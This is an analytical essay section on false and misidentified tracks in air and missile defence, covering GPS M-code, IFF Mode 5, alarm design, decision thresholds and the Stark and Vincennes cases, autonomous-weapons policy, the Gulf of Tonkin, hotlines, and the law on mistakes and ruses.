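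The United States has developed M-code, an encrypted GPS signal that resists jamming and spoofing better than the older military signal. Work began in 1999, the first satellite able to broadcast M-code was launched in 2005, and the Pentagon hoped that its forces could start using it in 2009. In July 2026, officials expected to finish testing receivers for ships and aircraft in fiscal 2027, according to Breaking Defense's *Light at the end of M-code's tunnel?* (2026). They had once planned the tests for 2025 and still had to find an available destroyer. Two programmes aim to put M-code receivers in fighters such as the F-16 and F-22, and each should have its first aircraft type ready for operations in fiscal 2029.

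By then, the Army had fielded nearly 4,000 M-code receivers, mainly on vehicles and for soldiers on foot. Congress's auditors have estimated that American forces might need up to a million, in some 700 weapon systems. The Army's receivers would be about 0.4% of that upper figure.

The ground system has caused even more trouble. On 17 April 2026 the Pentagon cancelled OCX, a new control system for the GPS satellites, after spending about $6.27 billion on it. Tests had found problems that would have put existing military and civilian GPS services at risk, according to the U.S. Space Force's *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System Next Generation Operational Control* (2026). The Space Force will keep upgrading the old control system, which already supports a basic form of M-code. Before the cancellation, DOT&E's *Global Positioning System (GPS) Enterprise* warned that delays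 to OCX put American and allied forces at risk because full M-code had not reached the field.

No investigation has found that false satellite signals caused any of the shootdowns described so far. Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 is the closest case, but the published findings describe a loss of GPS, and authentication cannot restore a jammed signal.

### Broadcasts from ships and aircraft

AIS and ADS-B messages carry no proof of who sent them. For ships, the likely remedy is VDES, a newer radio system that can carry more data. Its designers plan to add authentication to make ship tracking more secure, according to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization agreed to let ships carry VDES in place of AIS. The change takes effect on 1 January 2028, according to the Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore's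 *SC No. 8 of 2026* (2026). Carrying VDES will be voluntary, according to DNV's *IMO MSC 111*, so ordinary AIS will probably remain in use for years.

Aviation does not yet have an agreed authentication method. *CABBA* (2023), which proposes one, explains that earlier designs did not fully meet two requirements: messages must work with the equipment aircraft already carry, and must not take up too much of a limited radio channel. In 2026, Moskowitz, Fernandez and colleagues were still circulating a draft, *ADS-B Authentication*. ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, also has only a draft standard, *SBAS Authentication Service SARPS*, for authenticating the correction signals that make satellite navigation more accurate for aircraft.

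Signed broadcasts would make it much harder to attribute a false voyage to a warship that was in port. But a signature only identifies the sender, so the position in the message can still be wrong if the sender is dishonest or has a faulty receiver. Better broadcasts would mostly improve the public map, and no defence is known to have fired because of that map.

### IFF and the last question before firing

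Crews can use identification friend or foe (IFF) to check a track before firing. The current Western version, Mode 5, encrypts both the defence's question and the aircraft's reply. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF* describes Lethal Interrogation, a final question that a crew sends just before releasing a weapon. A friendly aircraft's equipment should answer this question even if the equipment is in standby.

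A missing reply is as ambiguous with encrypted IFF as with older IFF, and a false track will not reply either. IFF can therefore save a real friendly aircraft that has been mislabelled, but it cannot expose a false track. Encryption would not have saved the Tornado in 2003, since its IFF had probably lost power.

In a large exercise in June 2013, American and allied aircraft flew 272 sorties to test whether different makers' Mode 5 equipment worked together. Most of the equipment assessed did, but Patriot and Aegis needed to improve their use of the last question, and DOT&E recommended testing them again. The Aegis equipment could not take part at first because the published instructions for switching it on were wrong.

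Defense Daily's *Raytheon Preparing Military Aircraft for IFF Mode 5 Mandate by Next June* (2019) reported that American forces and NATO had to replace the previous version with Mode 5 by 30 June 2020. The equipment can still fail after such a deadline is met, and TWZ's list of the Gettysburg's intermittent faults in 2024 includes a failure to display what appear to be Mode 5 replies. No published source connects this failure with the problems of 2013. The Navy says it has since worked to correct the software across its ships. The $55 million it reports spending covers Aegis faults in general, so the cost of the IFF repairs alone is not public.

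### Labels and exercise data

A track may combine reports from several sensors and units, and the person looking at it may not know which. A data-origin label records who or what supplied each piece of information. It can show that three apparently separate reports all came from one radar, or that someone guessed a hostile identity, but it cannot prove that a track is real.

On the Vincennes, for example, the captain's large screen could have labelled the "F-14" identification as typed by a sailor and shown the recorded civilian IFF replies beside it. Rogers or his adviser might then have asked where the identification came from, though they might also have been too busy to read the label.

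Origin records of this kind let Bergman trace the false warship positions to data from shore stations.

Published descriptions of Patriot and Aegis give little idea of how much of a track's history their operators can see. In the 2013 exercise, some command systems had a Mode 5 identification but could not pass it directly over Link 16, because units had implemented the message standard inconsistently. Analysts later had to reconstruct the missing data by a "complex and time-consuming methodology". Labels are useful across a force only if every unit's software can send and read them, so one of the main drawbacks is that many systems must be upgraded together. Another is that labels take up the operator's attention.

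After 1979, NORAD spent $16 million to separate exercise data from live data. This separation helps prevent operators from mistaking an exercise track for a real one, but it has no effect on interference, broken IFF or a wrong label on a real aircraft.

Physically separating simulated tracks from live systems may also make training less realistic. Crews learn to question false tracks by practising on them, preferably with the displays they will use in war. A force that trains this way will show its operators more simulated tracks, so it will need a more dependable way to keep them out of live operations. A clear label on every simulated track would help, but physical separation does not depend on operators noticing a label.

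### Alarms for inconsistent data

A computer can compare a report with earlier reports, with data from other equipment and with what is physically possible. The Georgia Tech team did this to find spoofed ships. The same checks can reveal a fault in the defence's own equipment, such as an IFF set that has stopped receiving replies from aircraft that should answer.

Such an alarm would not have depended on anyone aboard the Gettysburg to pass on a warning. Earlier IFF failures there were not properly reported up the chain of command. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, who wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the carrier's group.

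Software of this kind probably costs much less than new satellites or a million receivers, though no published figure allows a comparison. Its drawback in use is false alarms. If a display showed 2,000 tracks a day and the software wrongly flagged only 1% of them, it would interrupt the crew 20 times a day.

Operators may eventually switch off an overly sensitive alarm. On the frigate USS Stark in 1987, an operator of the equipment that listened for enemy radar had silenced its audible missile warning. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, he said it went off too easily and distracted him from other signals. Two missiles hit the ship, and neither of the equipment's two operators saw a warning on the screen.

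The designers must also decide what the defence should do when its sources disagree. If it always holds fire, it will sometimes let a real missile through. Cruz and colleagues warn that an AI aid facing such a disagreement might choose the wrong action and let the threat hit a friendly target.

### How sure is sure enough?

At some point a crew has to fire or hold fire on the evidence it has. Decision theory offers a simple rule. Let p be the probability that the track is a real attack, W the cost of a wrongful shot and M the cost of a missed attack. If the crew fires, the expected cost is (1 − p) × W. If it holds fire, the expected cost is p × M. Firing is therefore justified only if

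p > W/(W + M)

Suppose an unidentified aircraft is approaching a ship. If it is an attacker and the crew holds fire, 37 people will die, as on the Stark, and if it is an airliner and the crew fires, 290 will die, as on Flight 655.

Threshold: 290/(290 + 37) = 0.89

By this count, the captain should be at least 89% sure of an attack before firing. If the only innocent possibility were a friendly jet with two people aboard, the threshold would be 2/(2 + 37), or about 5%. For a false track in an otherwise empty sky, it would be close to zero, because a wrongful shot would waste little more than the missile. The crew does not know which case applies, so W is a guess. Even a shot at a false track can kill someone, as Hawley believes happened to Lieutenant White.

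The 5% result is uncomfortable because it appears to excuse the crew that shot down the Tornado. About 68% of hostile labels were correct in the illustration based on the 2003 war, far above 5%. But counting only deaths leaves out other harms of a wrongful shot, such as those that follow when friendly pilots come to fear their own side's missiles. More seriously, the calculation leaves out the crew's option to wait, which would probably have saved the aircraft.

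A further check is worth making if the wrongful shots it prevents outweigh the attacks that get through because of the delay. Let c be the chance that the check clears an innocent target, and q the chance that the delay makes it too late to stop a real attack. If the crew would otherwise fire, and the check never wrongly clears an attacker, it should wait when

(1 − p) × c × W > p × q × M

Suppose the captain is 90% sure that the same aircraft is attacking, which is just above the threshold, and that a radio call would show that an airliner is harmless half the time.

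Expected deaths prevented: 0.1 × 0.5 × 290 = 14.5

Expected deaths caused by delay: 0.9 × q × 37 = 33.3 × q

The call is worth making unless the chance of being too late is above about 44%. For an aircraft several minutes away, that chance may be close to zero, and the captain should check even if already fairly sure. For a missile seconds from impact, it may be close to 1. A captain cannot work this out during an attack, but the people who write procedures and design displays can do so beforehand. They would need to know how long real crews take to decide, but Jones and colleagues left the timing of human decisions in air and missile defence to future work.

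### USS Stark

Commanders have good reason to worry about acting too late. On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet missiles at USS Stark in the central Persian Gulf, apparently mistaking the frigate for an Iranian ship. Both hit, killing 37 of the crew. The Stark had not fired a weapon or used any countermeasure, according to the investigation report the U.S. Navy (2018) later released.

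An AWACS aircraft had reported the fighter about an hour before the attack, and the ship's own radar was tracking it by 20:58. In the Naval Institute's account, a radar operator asked at 21:03 for permission to send the standard radio warning, and the officer in charge of the watch replied, "No, wait." Two minutes later the fighter turned towards the ship, about 32 nautical miles (60 km) away, and the watch missed the turn. The first missile left the aircraft at 21:07 and hit at 21:09. The second followed within about half a minute.

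The crew expected the fighter to fly past because Iraqi aircraft had flown about 330 similar missions in nine months, and the United States treated Iraq almost as an ally. The officers had started organising the watch to collect information for a routine report on the aircraft. They tried to catch up in the last minutes, but two important posts in the combat information centre were empty.

A precaution against firing at the wrong target had left the Stark's Phalanx gun in standby when the missiles hit. Captain Glenn Brindel told reporters that he normally kept it in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. The worry was reasonable, since four years later USS Jarrett's gun fired in automatic mode at another American ship's chaff.

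The Stark had a correct second source, a lookout who saw the launch. The sighting was first identified as something on the surface, but the lookout then reported an incoming missile. That report reached the combat information centre but not the officer in charge. A second source can reveal a missed attack as well as a false alarm, if the report reaches the person who can act on it.

The crew skipped a quick and harmless check, the radio call, and did not prepare to fire while they waited, so checking did not cause this disaster. Three days earlier, the crew of another American ship, the destroyer USS Coontz, asked the pilot of an approaching Iraqi Mirage to identify himself when he was 39 miles away. While they waited for an answer, they turned the ship to bring its weapons to bear, loaded a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The Mirage never turned towards them. That pilot may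 never have meant to attack, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows that a crew can ask questions and get ready at the same time.

Even so, a captain could understandably take a simpler lesson from the Stark, that hesitating can get a crew killed. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reports that the Navy's investigator, Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, found the ship's systems could have defended it "if properly employed". A Navy review recommended courts-martial for Brindel and the officer in charge of the watch, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief. They received reprimands instead and left the Navy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*. The Patriot soldiers who shot down White's F/A-18, by contrast, faced no disciplinary action.

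A commander who remembers such outcomes may give a missed attack more weight than a wrongful shot, regardless of how much harm each would do to other people. The Navy's new rules after the Stark added to this pressure by stressing that captains did not have to wait for the first shot, and the Vincennes destroyed Flight 655 fourteen months later. Captains also have a reason to avoid wrongful shots, since the Navy relieved the Gettysburg's captain after one. But commanders will probably resist any new check that delays firing unless somebody can show them that it will finish in time.

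### Aircraft and missiles

People often have time to help check an aircraft track. Rogers had nearly four minutes, and the Stark's officers had about an hour. The main doubt is usually whose aircraft it is, and a second radar will often confirm only that something is there. The most useful checks are therefore IFF, a radio call, another unit's identification, and a display that shows where a hostile label came from. Several of these can happen at once while the crew prepares to fire.

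A missile leaves much less time, and the more pressing question may be whether it exists. Admiral Cooper's 9 to 15 seconds is too little time to telephone anyone. The checks that suit missiles are ones people complete beforehand, such as separating exercise data and making sure the watch knows which equipment is broken, and ones a computer can run immediately, such as comparing a track with an independent sensor. A satellite warning may arrive in time for a ballistic missile with several minutes to fly. For a missile that appears close to the ship, the crew may have only the ship's own sensors.

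Dividing the checks this way is risky because a crew may misclassify the track. The Patriot crews in both shootdowns of 2003 and the Gettysburg's crew all thought they were firing at missiles, and all hit friendly aircraft. If tracks labelled as missiles skip the slower checks, a mislabelled aircraft loses the protection it most needs. An IFF query is quick enough to be worth sending even to a supposed missile. A reply would reveal the mistake, although silence would not prove that the track was a missile.

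## Rules for holding fire and containing a mistaken shot

When a crew cannot check a track in time, tighter orders about when it may fire can prevent some shots at doubtful tracks. If a crew still fires by mistake, governments decide whether the shot remains an isolated accident or leads to more fighting.

### Who may fire

American air-defence units work under one of three weapons control orders. Under "weapons free", a crew may fire at any aircraft it has not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at aircraft it has positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", it may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. The choice of order matters most when nobody can identify a track. A false track cannot answer an IFF query, so a crew may fire at it under weapons free, but under weapons tight the crew needs some positive evidence that it is hostile.

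None of these orders takes away the right to self-defence. American rules of engagement give every unit commander an "inherent right and obligation" to defend the unit if it is attacked or there is a clear sign that an attack is coming. The crews that fired at Flight 655, the Tornado and the Truman's returning jets all believed they were under attack, so stricter control over firing for other reasons would probably not have stopped them.

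Commanders could require permission even for self-defence, but this helps only if the person giving it knows more than the crew. Captain Rogers told his commander in Bahrain what he intended to do, and the commander agreed without usable information of his own. A headquarters that knows where friendly aircraft are flying could help, provided the crew can reach it. By Iran's account, the operator who shot down Flight 752 tried to contact his commanders and fired when he could not get through.

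The military reply is that a force may be destroyed while it waits for permission to fire. When the Pentagon released its findings on the Vincennes in August 1988, Admiral Crowe said that Rogers had too little time to resolve every ambiguity and still keep his ship and crew safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The 37 deaths on USS Stark support his argument, as does the April 2003 order that forbade Patriot units to fire without permission, even in self-defence. In Hawley's view, that order made the units useless against ballistic missiles.

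This is a good argument against slowing decisions in the last minute of an engagement, but a much weaker defence of earlier decisions. The Vincennes was under an airway, in Iranian waters, because its captain had chased gunboats there. Iran left its airspace open in January 2020 while its missile crews were expecting an American attack. Commanders had more time to make both decisions than the crews had to decide whether to fire. Stricter rules about closing airspace or pursuing an enemy would not have left anyone defenceless against a missile already on its way.

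Limits on automatic fire work in a similar way, because a commander can set them before an attack. They can restrict the area, the length of time or the type of target, as when the Army allows automatic fire only at missiles. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes an example from outside air defence, a small weapon called LOCAAS that would search an area for missile launchers and attack them itself. It could search 62 square miles at a distance of up to 70 miles, and a larger area closer in. The Pentagon developed and successfully tested LOCAAS but never fielded it, because its leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially over larger areas or longer searches.

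Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, writes that Patriot and Aegis can quickly return to human control, which is especially important when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace. But crews have to know which command does this. The 2003 standby order was a limit of this kind, and an officer unintentionally undid it.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on weapons that can choose their own targets is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets without further human input once someone has switched it on. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or groups of targets that a person has selected. By these definitions, Patriot is autonomous in automatic mode and semi-autonomous when an operator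 has to approve each shot.

CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", although people often believe it does. Its central rule is that designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for urgent military need. Congress has drawn up a requirement for notice of such waivers, in *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*.

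A weapon does not need these reviews if operators supervise it and it defends a crewed ship or an occupied base against an attack too fast or too large for people to handle. The exception allows targets such as missiles and drones, but not people. It seems to cover Phalanx on a warship, or Patriot defending an air base against missiles, so the reviews, which are the policy's strictest procedure, largely do not apply to the systems in this history.

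Other parts of the directive still apply to them. Designers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, make its controls easy for trained operators to understand, and give clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The command post lacked such procedures on 2 April 2003.

Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive makes clear what level of judgment is "appropriate" or who decides. It also noted that the new version had replaced "shall" with "will", which can read as a prediction instead of an obligation. A Pentagon official told campaigners that the change was unintentional. Breaking Defense reported that the policy had grown from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to help officials through it, but set no major new limits on developing such weapons.

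On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which requires the Pentagon to update the directive again within 90 days and review it every year. It is meant to speed up the military's adoption of AI and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", while keeping systems reliable and controllable. Just Security still described the update as "pending" in late July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline.

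A week after the memorandum, U.S. senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a hurried update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to trigger such incidents, because a host country could respond by closing its bases or airspace to American forces. He gives a plausible motive but no example, and asks whether the Pentagon has assessed if adversaries want to do this.

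In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande worry more about moving too slowly. They argue that Russia is learning from every use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine and that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". They want American forces to experiment now, in controlled exercises. They also want the directive, which applies mainly to the drone or missile, to treat software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon in its own right.

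This second proposal would suit air defence, where the dangerous mistake is often a wrong label in a computer and the missile then works as commanded. Its effect would depend on the wording. Bondar and Mande's formal definition still covers only software that can engage without further human intervention, which would exclude a program that labels a track hostile and prompts an operator to approve the shot. But they also write that the directive should cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which would probably include such a program.

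### When a person has really decided

Work's paper, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, proposes seven principles for using such weapons in combat. A responsible human chain of command must oversee their use. Only people may decide to start a sequence of actions that could kill, and they cannot transfer responsibility for it to a machine. Anyone who authorises or operates a weapon must know enough about its performance, the target and the surroundings to judge whether an attack is lawful.

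The fifth and sixth principles are more contentious. Work argues that once a person has deliberately started a lawful attack, the weapon may finish it without further supervision and still meet the standard of human judgment. He gives the example of a bomb dispenser that releases 40 small weapons over a group of vehicles. Each one picks its own target within seconds, so supervising them all would take 40 operators. He thinks a blanket rule requiring a person to be able to intervene at every step might push commanders back to unguided weapons, which would do more damage to bystanders.

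The seventh principle requires commanders to act if they have evidence that a weapon is not behaving as expected, and requires an investigation of any unintended attack on noncombatants. Possible causes of such an attack include hacking, spoofing, poor training, misidentification and malfunction.

In the bomb example, a person has already chosen a real group of vehicles. An air-defence commander who switches on automatic mode approves attacks on tracks that do not exist yet, and cannot know whether any of them will be false. Work's fourth principle partly addresses this problem, because a commander who knows that the system produces false tracks has a reason to restrict it. But knowing this did not help the Patriot crews of 2003 tell which tracks were false.

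Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control over a particular shot. The operator must understand how the system chooses targets and where it is weak, understand the surrounding situation, and be able to scrutinise the system's decision instead of over-trusting it. They want international law to require all three, as well as the ability to abort. Many semi-automatic engagements would fail this test even though a person pressed the button. Bode and Watts accept that good training is necessary but do not expect it to solve the problem.

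Their standard is better suited to false tracks, because it depends on whether the operator could have noticed the mistake. It is also much harder to meet, since a crew with ten seconds cannot check much. If applied strictly, it might forbid defending a ship against a fast missile. Work's standard permits that defence but could also approve a shot that nobody had a real chance to question.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) defends human judgment, drawing on a mistake of his own. He was leading an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009 when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated enemy fighters. He authorised fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos still wants a person to make such decisions in ground combat, though he thinks AI might have helped by flagging contradictions. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the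 open ocean, where there is less clutter. However, Patriot's worst mistakes happened when many friendly aircraft were flying.

### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary bombs. On 21 November 2026 its members agreed in Geneva to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

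Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on rules to limit machines' ability to kill without human control. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any member can block a text. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

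Even a binding treaty might do little about false tracks. People authorised most of the mistaken shots in this history, so rules about machines that fire by themselves might not cover those shots. Governments could also exempt existing air defences. Bode and Watts complain that diplomats have tended to regard these systems as harmless because they supposedly work under strict limits. In their view, decades of use have made a very small human role seem normal, and a treaty could accept it. They want states to open their actual practices to scrutiny. That would be useful whatever the outcome of the talks in Geneva, though few armed forces would want to publish their rules for holding fire.

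### The Gulf of Tonkin, August 1964

On 2 August 1964, three North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer USS Maddox in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later, the Maddox and another destroyer, USS Turner Joy, reported a second attack. Their crews had radar and sonar contacts, believed torpedoes were coming at them, and fired into the dark.

The first attack was real, but the second almost certainly never happened. A few hours after the reported second attack, Captain John Herrick, who commanded the two ships, cabled that many of the contacts looked doubtful. He suggested that "freak weather effects on radar and overeager sonarmen" might explain them, and advised a complete evaluation before any further action. He still thought the first part of the second attack had been genuine.

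Officials in Washington gave more weight to intercepted North Vietnamese messages that seemed to confirm the attack. President Lyndon Johnson announced retaliation late that evening, and on 5 August carrier aircraft bombed torpedo-boat bases and an oil depot. One American pilot was killed and another spent more than eight years as a prisoner. On 7 August Congress passed a resolution authorising the president to use force in Southeast Asia, with only two senators voting against it. Johnson relied on the resolution as he expanded the war.

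Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, later reviewed the agency's intercepts in a secret study that it released in 2005. He concluded that there had been no attack on 4 August. Analysts had misread some messages, and most of the messages that contradicted the reported attack never reached the officials deciding what to do.

The ships' gunfire did no known harm. The damage came from the report that they had been attacked, which reached Washington before doubts about it could change anyone's mind. A defence that fires at a false track may likewise report a battle, and a government may retaliate because of that report. In 2018, the Syrian military withdrew its claim of a raid within hours, before anyone had retaliated.

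The United States might well have gone to war without the mistake. Johnson's officials had already been planning air strikes and had drafted a resolution for Congress, and the real attack two days earlier had made a second one believable. The case is good evidence that a false contact can set off retaliation within a day when a government is ready to act, but weaker evidence that one could start a war between countries that wanted to avoid it. Nobody is known to have deliberately created the false contacts.

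### Flight 655 and the settlement

The shootdown of Flight 655 did not lead to a wider war. The United States admitted on the same day that it had fired, and released a public version of its inquiry seven weeks later. The *Los Angeles Times* article reports that Washington had by then apologised and told Iran it would offer the families compensation. But Pentagon leaders said Iran bore a heavy share of the blame for letting an airliner fly into a battle. They disciplined nobody and withdrew a letter of censure that one officer had received. Iran accused the Americans of shooting the aircraft down deliberately.

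In May 1989 Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, arguing that the United States had broken treaties that protect civil aviation. The two governments settled in February 1996, before the court ruled. The United States agreed to pay $131.8 million to end this and other claims, including $61.8 million for the families of the Iranian victims. The families were to receive $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each of the others. The US government expressed deep regret but did not accept legal liability.

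Iran probably held back in July 1988 because it was exhausted. It had been fighting Iraq for almost eight years and was losing ground, and it accepted a UN ceasefire plan two weeks after the shootdown. Some accounts suggest that the shootdown helped persuade Iran's leaders to stop fighting, because they took it as a sign that the United States was about to enter the war fully. The settlement cannot explain Iran's restraint, because it came more than seven years later.

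A stronger or less exhausted country than Iran might have struck back. Still, the United States' prompt admission probably helped, since Iran did not have to work out who had fired, and the inquiry gave both sides an account they could argue about in court. After the Gulf of Tonkin incident, by contrast, the US government treated its mistaken report of an attack as established fact for years.

### Could a third party start the fight?

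In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the American strategist Herman Kahn discussed "catalytic war", in which a third country deliberately starts a war between two great powers. James Johnson revived the idea in a 2021 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, arguing that AI and cyber tools could give smaller states and non-state groups new ways to draw nuclear powers into a conflict. Bergman's concern is similar. False warship tracks might help to justify an attack, although the person planting them could belong to one of the two sides.

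The closest historical precedent is from May 1967, when the Soviet Union told Egypt that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. Egypt's chief of staff went to Syria to check and found no sign of them. President Gamal Abdel Nasser moved his army into Sinai anyway. By the time he had a reliable correction, he was already committed to a public show of strength, and he may have had his own reasons to continue. War with Israel began on 5 June. Historians disagree about whether the Soviets knew their report was false and what they wanted from it.

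An earlier attempt failed in 1954, when Egyptian police caught an Israeli spy ring that had planted firebombs at American and British sites in Egypt, intending others to take the blame. The scandal did lasting damage to Israel's government. A country planning something similar would have to consider what would happen if its two targets found out.

Neither case involved a radar, and no public case shows a third party using a fabricated track to make two others fight. The false track the CIA created off Cuba drew out fighters, but the CIA was working for the defenders' actual adversary. To start a war, a false track would also have to be believed during the hours or days in which governments compare evidence and talk to each other, though about half a day was long enough in 1964.

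### Hotlines and agreements at sea

Direct lines between governments can help them challenge false reports sooner. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after messages between them had travelled slowly during the Cuban missile crisis. On 8 June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, USS Liberty, killing 34 people. Israel said it had mistaken the ship for an Egyptian one, an explanation some survivors have never accepted. The United States sent carrier aircraft towards the Liberty, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake the flights for an attack on Egypt.

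A hotline can do little to stop a shot that a crew must decide on in seconds, and it works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

A hotline warning can also come too late. In September 2018 Syrian air defences firing at Israeli jets hit a Russian Il-20 surveillance aircraft instead, killing 15 people. Russia said that Israel had used the two countries' hotline less than a minute before its raid, too late to move the aircraft, and accused the Israeli pilots of using it as cover. Israel denied this and blamed the Syrian crews. President Putin then spoke of a chain of tragic accidents, and Russia responded by sending Syria better air-defence missiles. Russia and Israel disagreed about what had happened, but they kept talking and did not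 fight.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement aimed to prevent dangerous encounters between American and Soviet warships, which had been harassing one another and sometimes colliding. The two navies agreed to keep clear of each other's formations, not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers, and to announce dangerous exercises in advance. They also agreed to exchange information about incidents through naval attachés, the officers posted to each other's embassies, and to meet every year to go over complaints.

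In a 1985 article in *International Security*, Sean Lynn-Jones called the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement a "quiet success" for arms control. Its annual meetings let naval officers deal with complaints before they became political disputes. The agreement was less effective when a government wanted a confrontation, as in February 1988, when Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about the right of innocent passage.

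Two later agreements are more relevant to the problem of false data, though neither was written with forged identities or fabricated tracks in mind. A 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities required American and Soviet forces to avoid interfering with each other's command and control networks in ways that could cause harm. The voluntary Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which 21 Pacific navies adopted in 2014, advises captains not to aim weapons or fire-control radars at other ships.

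*AI and International Stability*, a 2021 CNAS paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" based on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. If an uncrewed aircraft or vessel behaves strangely, the other side may not know whether somebody ordered it, its software failed or an outsider interfered. Agreed rules of behaviour and a channel for asking questions would make it easier to find out.

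The reform would be modest and probably worthwhile. But a navy cannot easily prove its software was at fault without revealing how the software works, and blaming the software would be a convenient excuse for a deliberate provocation. The 1972 agreement worked partly because officers could see what the other ship had done. After an incident with a false track, one side may have only a recording from its own computer, which the other side has no reason to trust. A useful agreement would therefore need to cover how the two sides preserve and share such records.

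### The law on mistakes and deception

Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to cancel the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. The United States and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but most lawyers regard the duty to verify as binding on every state. "Feasible" means practicable at the time, taking military needs into account, so a captain with four minutes to decide must do more to verify a target than one with ten seconds.

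The protocol also says that in case of doubt, an attacker must presume that an object normally used by civilians is not serving a military purpose. The standing instruction in the Gulf in 1988, to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", tended towards the opposite presumption. A lawyer for the Navy could argue that the label did not authorise firing, and that a radar echo does not show whether an object is normally used by civilians.

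An honest mistake of fact usually protects the person who fired from criminal punishment. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, a mistake excludes responsibility if it means the accused lacked the intent or knowledge that the crime requires. Courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. A crew that skipped an easy check has a weaker case, and its own country can still punish negligence.

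The law protects a state that makes an honest mistake less than it protects its soldiers, and lawyers disagree about whether such a mistake excuses force used against another state in supposed self-defence. The International Court of Justice took a strict line in 2003 in the *Oil Platforms* case, about American attacks on Iranian platforms in 1987 and 1988. The United States said it was responding to Iranian attacks on shipping, including a missile that had hit a tanker. The court found insufficient evidence that Iran was responsible and did not accept the claim of self-defence, although it rejected Iran's claim for compensation on other grounds. A government that retaliated for an attack staged by someone else could likewise have its claim of self-defence rejected.

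The protocol permits ruses of war, including camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. A fabricated track that makes an enemy waste missiles on empty sky would normally be a ruse, much like a dummy tank. The protocol forbids perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by betraying their trust in a legal protection, for instance by pretending to surrender or to be a civilian. A combat aircraft that posed as an airliner to attack a ship would be committing perfidy. The ban also protects real airliners, because a crew that suspects a trick is less likely to trust their civilian signals.

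A deception intended to make air defences shoot down an airliner could not be excused as a ruse of war, because the deceiver would be using the defenders' missiles to attack civilians. Other rules apply in peacetime. Members of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for radio and telecommunications, have agreed to help prevent false or deceptive identification signals, but its constitution leaves them largely free to use military radio as they choose.

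A country that staged an attack to start a fight between two others could not rely on the law of ruses either, because that law covers only deception of an enemy in an armed conflict. The victims could accuse it of unlawful intervention or even an unlawful use of force, but they would first have to identify it. Five years after Bergman published his evidence of false warship tracks, nobody has publicly proved who made them.
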